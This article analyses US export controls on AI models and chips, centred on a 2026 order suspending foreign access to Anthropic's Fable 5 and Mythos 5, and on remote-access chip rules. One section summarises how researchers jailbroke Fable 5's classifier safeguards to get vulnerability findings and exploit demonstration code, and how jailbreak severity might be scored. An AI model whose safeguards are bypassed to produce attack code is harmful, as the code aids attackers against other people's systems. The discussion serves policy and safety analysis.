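# National Controls on Access to AI Models and Compute within Regional and Plurilateral Frameworks

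## What is restricted, and the kinds of agreement involved

National controls on access to artificial intelligence (AI) are the rules by which a government decides who may obtain or use an AI model, its underlying files, or the computing power that runs it. Together, a state's rules form its access regime, and most of them come from export-control law. They apply mainly to frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and to the specialised chips that developers use to train and run them. Many of the governments concerned also negotiate common rules and promises about AI in trade blocs, the G7 and looser groups. A state may therefore restrict other countries' access to a technology that it has agreed to govern jointly with them.

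In June 2026 a US government order ended foreign access to Claude Fable 5, a model made by the US company Anthropic. Sean McDonnell, who runs a business in the UK, lost the model mid-project, according to a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel. He had a backup plan, but Cash-Online reported in *Gründliche Prüfung statt Hype* that the cut-off caught many other European companies unprepared. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order named only foreign nationals, but to comply, the company had to disable the model for every customer. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that access began to return on 1 July, after the US Commerce Department lifted the controls.

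The British and American governments both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, subscribe to the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and belong to the G7. None of this obliged the United States to keep a commercial model available to British firms. Birchall (2026), in *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*, quoted Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, describing the idea of an American cut-off as "one that almost nobody took seriously until this weekend".

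### Four objects of control

A government can limit foreign access to AI by restricting chips, model weights, the use of a model over a network, or rented computing power. Weights are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone with the weights file and enough hardware can run the model. The four differ in who has possession after delivery, and therefore in what a government can still do at that point.

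| Object | Who holds it | What crosses the border | Withdrawal after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer, usually a data-centre operator | The hardware | No practical recall, though the state can attach legal duties to later use |
| Model weights | The developer, plus anyone who has received a copy | A file | No |
| Use of a model over a network | The developer or its cloud provider | Questions and answers, never the weights | Yes, within hours |
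| Rented computing power | The data-centre operator | The customer's data, programs and results | Yes, though the customer keeps results already downloaded |

A government has most of its leverage over chips before they are shipped. For example, the US government set conditions on certain exports to China (Federal Register, 2026). Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves, and the recipient must screen its own remote customers. The last condition depends on the buyer's good conduct after the chips arrive. US officials have since tried to extend their control past delivery. Under a November 2026 rule, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need new authorisation if the operator changes how it uses them, according to National Law Review's *BIS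 Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*.

Weights are the hardest item for a state to control, because a copied file cannot be recalled. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives the threshold as 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations in training. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, and formally removed it in November 2026.

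This kind of control does not reach open-weight models once their developers have published the weights. How much that matters depends on how capable those models are. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer scheduled the release of its full weights for late July 2026. On 41 tasks in writing attack code for a browser component, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most severe outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, which the strongest closed models achieved on about twenty of the tasks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results overstate what ordinary customers could do with those models. Even so, the gap suggests that restricting access to a closed model still denies users some capability, at least in this field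 and for now.

When a customer uses a model over a network, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The customer sends and receives text, often through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one program call another. Woodward and Rogoyski note that US doctrine had not generally treated such foreign use of American software services as an export, and that the June 2026 action stretched that doctrine. The action also showed that the supplier's government can withdraw this form of access completely. A firm that relies on such a model in its daily work then has no copy to run, and usually no claim under its contract.

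A customer that rents computing power gets time on chips in another company's data centre, on which it can run or train its own model. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers US export controls. BIS had reasoned that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", and so had left the service uncontrolled. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could therefore, in many cases, rent one in a third country. In announcing the November 2026 rule, BIS (2026) gave as its reason that remote computing arrangements should not circumvent the existing restrictions on shipment.

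### The vocabulary of export control

A licence is a government's permission for a transaction that the law otherwise forbids. Officials can refuse it or attach conditions, such as the screening and testing duties for chips described above. Exporting means sending a controlled item out of the country, whether physically or electronically, so emailing a controlled file abroad counts as an export.

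A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. The United States claims authority over re-exports of US-origin items and, in some cases, of items made in foreign factories with US technology. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying recipients headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Malaysian reseller that ships a covered server to a Thai company therefore needs a US licence. If the reseller sells it to another Malaysian company instead, the sale is an in-country transfer under US law, which can also need a licence.

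A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign national, which the law treats as an export to that person's country even when both parties are in the United States. The June 2026 order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* traces how responsibility can also pass to other companies through API connections. For example, if an Indian engineer in an American bank's New York office uses an internal tool that sends requests to a controlled model, the bank may be making a deemed export even though no one there has opened the model directly.

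An end-use control depends on what someone will do with an item, or for whom, whereas the rules described so far depend on where it goes or who receives it. The November 2026 rule is an end-use control. It requires a supplier to have a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from Macau or countries in "Country Group D:5" (the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China) remote use of computing power above a set threshold, wherever the data centre is. "Knowledge" here includes awareness of a high probability of such use, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a supplier cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

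Some controls apply based on who owns a company rather than where it operates. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, even when the subsidiary operates elsewhere. Two firms in Singapore can therefore face different American rules because they have different owners. Trade agreements mostly treat goods according to territory and origin, which is one reason they are hard to reconcile with export controls.

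### Types of agreement

Members of a customs union remove tariffs on substantially all trade among themselves and charge substantially the same tariffs on goods from outside. This shared tariff is a common external rule, so an importer does not get a lower tariff by choosing one member's port over another's. The European Union is the best-known example.

Members of a free-trade area also remove tariffs on substantially all trade among themselves, but each keeps its own tariff on goods from the rest of the world. They therefore need rules of origin to determine which goods count as a member's own. Without these rules, importers would bring goods in through the member with the lowest tariff, a practice trade lawyers call deflection. The United States, Mexico and Canada form a free-trade area under their 2020 agreement.

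A technology-control regime is an arrangement in which governments agree on a list of sensitive items and each then grants or refuses licences under its own law. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, works this way. It succeeded CoCom, the committee through which Western states coordinated their restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc.

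"Plurilateral framework" is the widest of these terms and means any agreement or shared programme among a limited group of states, whether or not they are neighbours. One example is the World Trade Organization's Government Procurement Agreement, whose parties must open certain public contracts to one another's firms but not to firms from the organisation's other members.

A list of favoured countries drawn up by one government is a unilateral measure, however many countries it names. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, adopts the political scientist John Ruggie's view that multilateral cooperation rests on general principles that "specify appropriate conduct for a class of actions". The AI Diffusion Rule had no such basis. It gave eighteen close allies preferential access, capped most other countries' imports of computing power, and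 shut out countries under arms embargoes almost entirely. The US government wrote these tiers and later scrapped them. Trusted partner status also lacks a basis in general principles. A trusted partner is a state or organisation that a controlling government has exempted from a restriction, so it holds a permission that the government can revoke rather than a right under a common rule.

What an agreement covers matters as much as its legal form. Some frameworks regulate safety by setting out how developers should test models, what they must report and who may inspect their work. Others determine who may buy or use models or chips. "Access" can refer to either inspection or use. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, contrasts two approaches to inspection. The EU's AI Act empowers the Commission's AI Office to request information and evaluate general-purpose models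 under published articles. A US executive order of June 2026 envisages developers voluntarily giving the US government access to new models before anyone else, with a classified threshold determining which models qualify. Neither measure gives a European company the right to use an American model.

Close cooperation on safety does not guarantee access to a model. Anthropic lists the UK's AI Security Institute among the bodies that tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, but British users lost access three days after launch.

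### How few states hold the supply

The firms that make the most capable models are based in the United States and China, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' share of the computing power for frontier systems at about ninety per cent. They appear to take the figure from the April 2026 Sovereign AI Index of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The figure measures control rather than location, so it counts an American company's data centre in Malaysia as American, even though Malaysian courts and police can reach it. A slightly wider group of states has leverage over chips, because the most advanced manufacturing takes place largely in Taiwan and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

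Newcomers would have to meet the cost of staying at the frontier, which, according to estimates cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. They also cite a figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025. France's Mistral, the usual European candidate, still trails its American rivals on frontier models, as Birchall reports, and the EU relies on foreign countries for more than 80 per cent of its digital products and infrastructure. After the June cut-off, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty, according to Antena 3's *După blocarea Mythos, Anthropic a oprit accesul la un nou model AI*. For most states, achieving such sovereignty is at best a long project, and in the meantime they depend on decisions taken in Washington or Beijing and on whatever promises they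 can obtain about those decisions.

A state can honour both its own restriction and a framework it shares with others if the framework deals only with safety testing, or if it leaves each licensing decision to the member concerned, as Wassenaar does. The two conflict when the framework promises members' firms something that a national order takes away. They also conflict when members treat outsiders differently. For example, if the United States exempted British firms from a restriction and Britain let anyone open an account with those firms, outsiders could use those accounts to get around the American restriction.

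A state that restricts access may be able to justify it under a treaty's security exception, which lets a state depart from its obligations in order to protect essential security interests. Whether it can enforce the restriction depends on who controls the model or chips. A government with authority over a model's developer can end the model's use the same day, long before any tribunal hears a complaint. Once chips are in a foreign data centre, the host state has more control over them, and the exporting government has to rely on licences, penalties and the host's cooperation.

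## How a government cuts off access to a model

The United States cut off foreign use of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a private letter to the company. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let developers choose whether to show new models to the government before release. The letter relied instead on export-control law, which the order had not changed.

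### The executive order of 2 June

In late May, the White House postponed an executive order nearly identical to the one it later signed, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Under the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Federal agencies had 60 days to design this scheme, so it did not yet exist when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic on 12 June.

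Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. This limits only what officials may do under section 3 and does not bar the government from blocking a release. Section 5 preserves the powers that other laws give departments, and it denies everyone a right to enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore use export-control law against a model without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have relied on section 3(c) in court.

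Some developers were already sharing models voluntarily. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2024, and that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI reached similar ones in May 2026. Anthropic had also worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this did not prevent the June letter.

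### The letter of 12 June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The law firm HSF Kramer dates the release of Mythos 5 to April, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives 9 June as the release date for both models.

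Anthropic received the letter, from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the text in News Times (2026), which reprinted a Bloomberg report, the company needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Anthropic described this as an order to suspend access by foreign nationals. Lutnick's wording was less strict than that, since the company could apply for a licence. It was also broader, because on its face "any destination" covers an American citizen using Fable 5 from an office in Paris.

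Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells one exporter that particular transactions need a licence. BIS had sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China. They need no published rule and bind only the recipient. The letter to Anthropic also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which again drew on Bloomberg. Two law firms, HSF Kramer and Spencer Fane (in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026), report that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic mentions no deadline and says that the order took effect immediately.

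Anthropic also shut out its American customers because it could not reliably sort users by nationality in real time. The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Business accounts made sorting harder because a foreign employee may be using an American company's account.

HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since amended its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. If the company becomes able to quickly separate users by nationality, a similar order could cut off only foreigners. American customers would then keep their access and have less reason to press the government to lift the order.

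### How access returned

Access came back in stages, and sooner for some users of Mythos 5 than for anyone using Fable 5.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public release | Release to selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Licence required for foreign access; Anthropic disables the model for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | Licence no longer required for listed organisations and their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees |
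| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | General access returns worldwide | Anthropic announces that access is restored |

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first because of who its customers were. It went to organisations that officials could name in an annex, whereas anyone could open a Fable 5 account. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, in which he wrote that the department had assessed "diversion risks", meaning the chance that a model reaches someone other than the approved user. That risk is easier to judge for a closed list than for the public.

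The exemption also made access depend on the organisation's nationality rather than the employee's. Anthropic described the approved group as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An Indian engineer employed by a listed American utility could use Mythos 5 again, but an Indian utility could not unless Commerce added it to the list. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

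Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That phrase gives other developers no standard to meet. Anthropic had by then trained a new safeguard against the weakness that prompted the letter. It also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify the government of significant weaknesses, supply computing power for government testing, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentions a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but it is unclear whether he made any particular promise a condition of lifting the controls.

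After 30 June neither model needed a licence under the letter, but foreign access to Mythos 5 remained uncertain. On 30 June Anthropic had restored the model only to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about other domestic and international partners. The next day the company announced that access to both models was restored, but did not say whether this included foreign partners.

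### The two legal grounds

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines the two powers that Lutnick's letter cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows Commerce to set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.

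The main difficulty with this ground is procedural. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before identifying the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip that process. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026).

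Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a congressional hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that "is informed" letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications. This is a defence of using a letter to impose a licence requirement, but it does not settle whether Commerce may also use one to designate a new technology under section 4817, which has its own process.

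The second ground fits the form of the letter better. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, an end-use control, lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk. But the firm finds it unprecedented to impose a worldwide requirement on those grounds, covering every foreign person whatever the country or purpose.

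The government could reply that accounts are easy to share or resell, so a customer in Canada might pass access to a Chinese military agency. Re-export rules address a similar concern. But almost any online service with military value could pose this risk, and section 744.22 requires the risk to be unacceptable, not just conceivable. To justify a worldwide rule, the government would need evidence that narrower measures, such as screening customers or blocking particular countries, could not reduce the risk enough.

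Both grounds also assume that export-control law covers AI models. The law applies to commodities, software and technology. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule covered only weights. The statute defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item in his letter. The regulations include the word "models" in their definition of technology, but it has been there since at least 1996, long before today's AI models existed. Commerce might find it easier to classify a model as software, but it would then have to deal with its own past advice about using software over a network.

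### Whether network use is an export

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued opinions on remote access to cloud-based software in 2009, 2011 and 2014. As Mayer Brown summarises them, such access is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code, and the same reasoning applies to deemed exports. The opinions are still on the BIS website, and companies have relied on them widely.

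By this reasoning, foreign use of Fable 5 is an export only if the model's answer is itself controlled technology, since the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown similarly suggests a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with the models' offensive outputs. If a model writes working attack code and sends it to someone abroad, information with military value has crossed a border. This argument supports controls on certain answers, but it is a weak basis for requiring a licence when a customer in Toronto wants help with a spreadsheet.

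The opinions are not a complete defence against the government, because they set out an agency's reading of its rules, which the agency can change. A court would probably want the agency to explain the change, because companies have long planned around the old position. According to News Times, Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a U.S. House bill, would add remote access to the activities covered by the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, alongside export, re-export and in-country transfer. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network connection from a different location than the item's. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

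Congress would have little need to add network use to the existing Act if the Act already covered it. Supporters of the bill describe it as closing a loophole, as FDD Action does in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and Mayer Brown treats it as evidence that BIS lacks the power it claimed in June. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has. Even if the bill passed, Commerce would still have to establish that a model is subject to US export jurisdiction, because the bill covers remote access only to items that are.

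The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Senators from both parties had introduced their own version in December 2025. Both versions went to the Senate Banking Committee, and the House bill was still there in June. By the end of November, lawmakers were instead trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, including a permanent ban on Chinese remote access to the most advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four bills as sources for the proposed text, and the Remote Access Security Act is not among them. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

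The courts have not answered the question either. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, which they used to build its product, and the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, and asked the court to set the directive aside. Anthropic took no part in the case. Legion dropped its claims within days of the news that Commerce had lifted the controls, as Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

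No judge therefore ruled on whether a model is a controlled item or whether using one over a network is an export. HSF Kramer concludes that companies may do better by negotiating than by suing, which was probably true for Anthropic. But negotiating lets the government repeat the action without having defended its legal basis. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, raised this concern in Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* when he asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

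### Limiting a release by request

While the Anthropic controls were in force, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, without sending a letter. On 26 June the company announced that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told officials who they were. It called this a "short-term step" towards wider release in the following weeks, while the government worked out a repeatable process under the June executive order. Axios reported that OpenAI also said such reviews were not sustainable.

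*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), which is critical of the controls, describes this as an extension of the Anthropic restrictions to OpenAI. OpenAI's own announcement describes it as a request, and the difference matters to anyone who wants to challenge the result. Legion could at least ask a court to set aside a directive. A foreign company waiting for GPT-5.6 had no directive to contest and no licence to apply for because, formally, OpenAI itself had decided whom to serve.

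Developers had reason to take the request seriously because of what had just happened to Anthropic. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. HSF Kramer reasonably calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'". The order itself disclaims mandatory licensing, but a developer that declines to take part now risks having a licence requirement imposed overnight under another law.

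### The security case and its critics

Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 supports much of the government's case. The company describes it as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards keep users of Fable 5 from those abilities. If someone found a general way past the safeguards and shared it, attackers abroad could use abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected defenders. Graylin and Rosenwasser accept that this could give a hostile actor real advantages against financial and infrastructure systems. A letter also takes effect quickly, which matters if the danger is already online.

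The evidence behind this letter is weaker. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Three that it considers less capable, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models tested on the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, attackers who lost access to Fable 5 could still get most of the same help from other models.

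Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding. Its tests also covered only what the Amazon method had produced, and officials may have worried more about what a better method could do. Fable 5's safeguards use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too, as a safety margin. Anthropic believed the Amazon method got through only this margin and unlocked routine defensive work. A "universal" jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful uses, and no one had found one for Fable 5 by the end of June. The government could still have seen a breach of the margin as a warning that the other safeguards might fail.

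There was no agreed way to judge such a warning, but Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's tests, the Amazon method would score low on added ability. The new classifier blocks the method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

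The administration and Anthropic disagree about how the decision came about. The administration says that Anthropic failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns. Anthropic says that the letter contained no specifics and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and said that CAISI makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". These statements are hard to reconcile unless CAISI reached that view after 12 June, or officials thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough.

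Members of Congress objected to the method as well as the evidence. In their June letter, the four House members asked whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to restore access. At the hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to all. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants it in a statute with a transparent process. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller change within existing law. BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it under a temporary export classification, so that every developer would know when a model might need a licence. Kessler expects more rules on the release of frontier models, but he told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to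 more national security".

Graylin and Rosenwasser are more concerned with the effect abroad. They argue that the cut-off taught foreign governments and companies to see dependence on American AI as a risk, and that Chinese open-weight models will gain from it. The day after the letter, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, promoting it as a model that customers anywhere could download and run. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of use among the top models in 2026.

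This evidence is weak, because Z.ai must have trained its model well before the letter. Graylin and Rosenwasser published their figures on 1 July, so most of the growth on OpenRouter cannot be a response to the cut-off. The figures show that many customers already had an alternative. Their point about staff is more direct, because a ban on foreign nationals can keep a company's own engineers from using the model they are meant to improve. They put the foreign-born share of technical employees at leading American laboratories at up to 70 per cent. The exemption of 26 June let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5.

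### Limits on access to Chinese models

China has discussed a tiered limit on foreign access to its own models, but as of July 2026, the Chinese rules that Graylin and Rosenwasser list did not include one. Those rules require developers to pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before they offer a generative AI service to the public. More than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Beijing could add conditions about foreign users to this existing process.

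A Chinese limit on foreign access would work best on models that Chinese companies run on their own servers, where the provider could refuse or restrict a foreign account much as Anthropic did. Beijing could also stop developers from publishing the weights of future models. It could do little about weights that are already public, such as those of Alibaba's Qwen, which Singapore's national model builds on.

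## How a government controls computing power abroad

A government that cannot recall published weights can still try to control the chips needed to run a model or train its successor. The United States has designed two systems for controlling chips abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 ranked countries, while the rule that replaced it in November 2026 depends mainly on which companies use the chips.

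### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended licence requirements to more countries. This made it harder to build data centres abroad with American technology. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let data centre operators apply to become "validated end users", as Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway To Export* describes. BIS would review an applicant's physical security and cybersecurity, among other things. Once approved, an operator could receive chips without a licence for each shipment, but it had to report to BIS and could not pass the chips to another company in the same country.

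The Biden administration made approved operators part of the much larger Diffusion Rule, which it announced on 13 January 2025. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the Allied powers' rationing system in the First World War. The rule placed dozens of countries in a middle group between the close allies and the embargoed countries. This group included India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Poland, so the rule treated some EU members worse than others.

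In each of these countries, all operators without special approval shared a cumulative cap on imports, so one operator's purchase left less for its competitors. An operator no longer had to compete for a share if it became a "national validated end user", which gave it access to more than six times its country's entire cap. To qualify, it had to re-examine its business with arms-embargoed countries. Washington could therefore influence which customers an Indian operator chose, even though the cap applied to India as a whole.

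The rule also exempted small purchases. Each year, a customer could buy up to 26,900,000 of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of computing power, without a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the White House put this at roughly 1,700 advanced graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use for AI.

The Diffusion Rule controlled closed model weights under a separate export classification, 4E091. Its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations applied to the total calculations in a training run, whereas TPP measures how fast a chip can calculate. A companion rule extended US authority to certain weights that developers produced abroad with American technology.

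In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. BIS took another eighteen months to repeal the rule, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure in the meantime which parts still applied, because some restated older guidance. BIS also issued a narrower warning that month, according to Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork For More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025). A company supplying chips to a foreign data centre might need a licence if it knew the chips would train models for Chinese parties and that those models could support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

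Chinese companies could still rent the chips for ordinary commercial work. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, and National Law Review attributes much of this to data centres built to serve customers in China.

The November 2026 rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule's country groups, its control on model weights and its approval scheme for data-centre operators. BIS kept the worldwide "foreign direct product rule" for advanced chips, under which the United States claims authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology. BIS no longer has an export classification specifically for model weights. To restrict them again, the government would have to write a new rule or send a letter to a particular company, as it did with Anthropic.

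### The end-use control of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so companies must obey it while the bureau collects comments. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority for skipping prior notice and comment. In its announcement, the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

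Section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations is the central provision. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" (total processing performance) to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. There are more than twenty arms-embargoed countries, including Russia, Iran and China, and the United States counts Hong Kong as part of China. The same requirement applies to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country.

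This control does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company could therefore rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, though other American laws might still apply.

BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply. It can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence, using the same type of letter it sent to Anthropic.

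The one exclusion covers computing power used only by a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates text, images or other new content does not qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule's preamble contradicts this exclusion by stating that operators serving recommender systems will need a licence after 90 days.

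### What the threshold means in chips

BIS calculates a chip's TPP from its peak speed and the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a 2 because this counts as two operations. It includes the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number, so that a chip doesn't score higher just because it handles shorter numbers. For example, a chip that runs twice as fast on four-bit numbers as on eight-bit numbers gets the same score for both.

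Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion eight-bit multiply-accumulate operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2 × 989.5 × 8, or about 15,832. Dividing the 12,000,000 TPP threshold by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the threshold with its 758th H100. The newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second and has a TPP of 36,000, so 334 of them are enough. BIS has not said how many chips its threshold equals. The TPP figures here and in the table below are National Law Review's estimates from manufacturers' performance claims.

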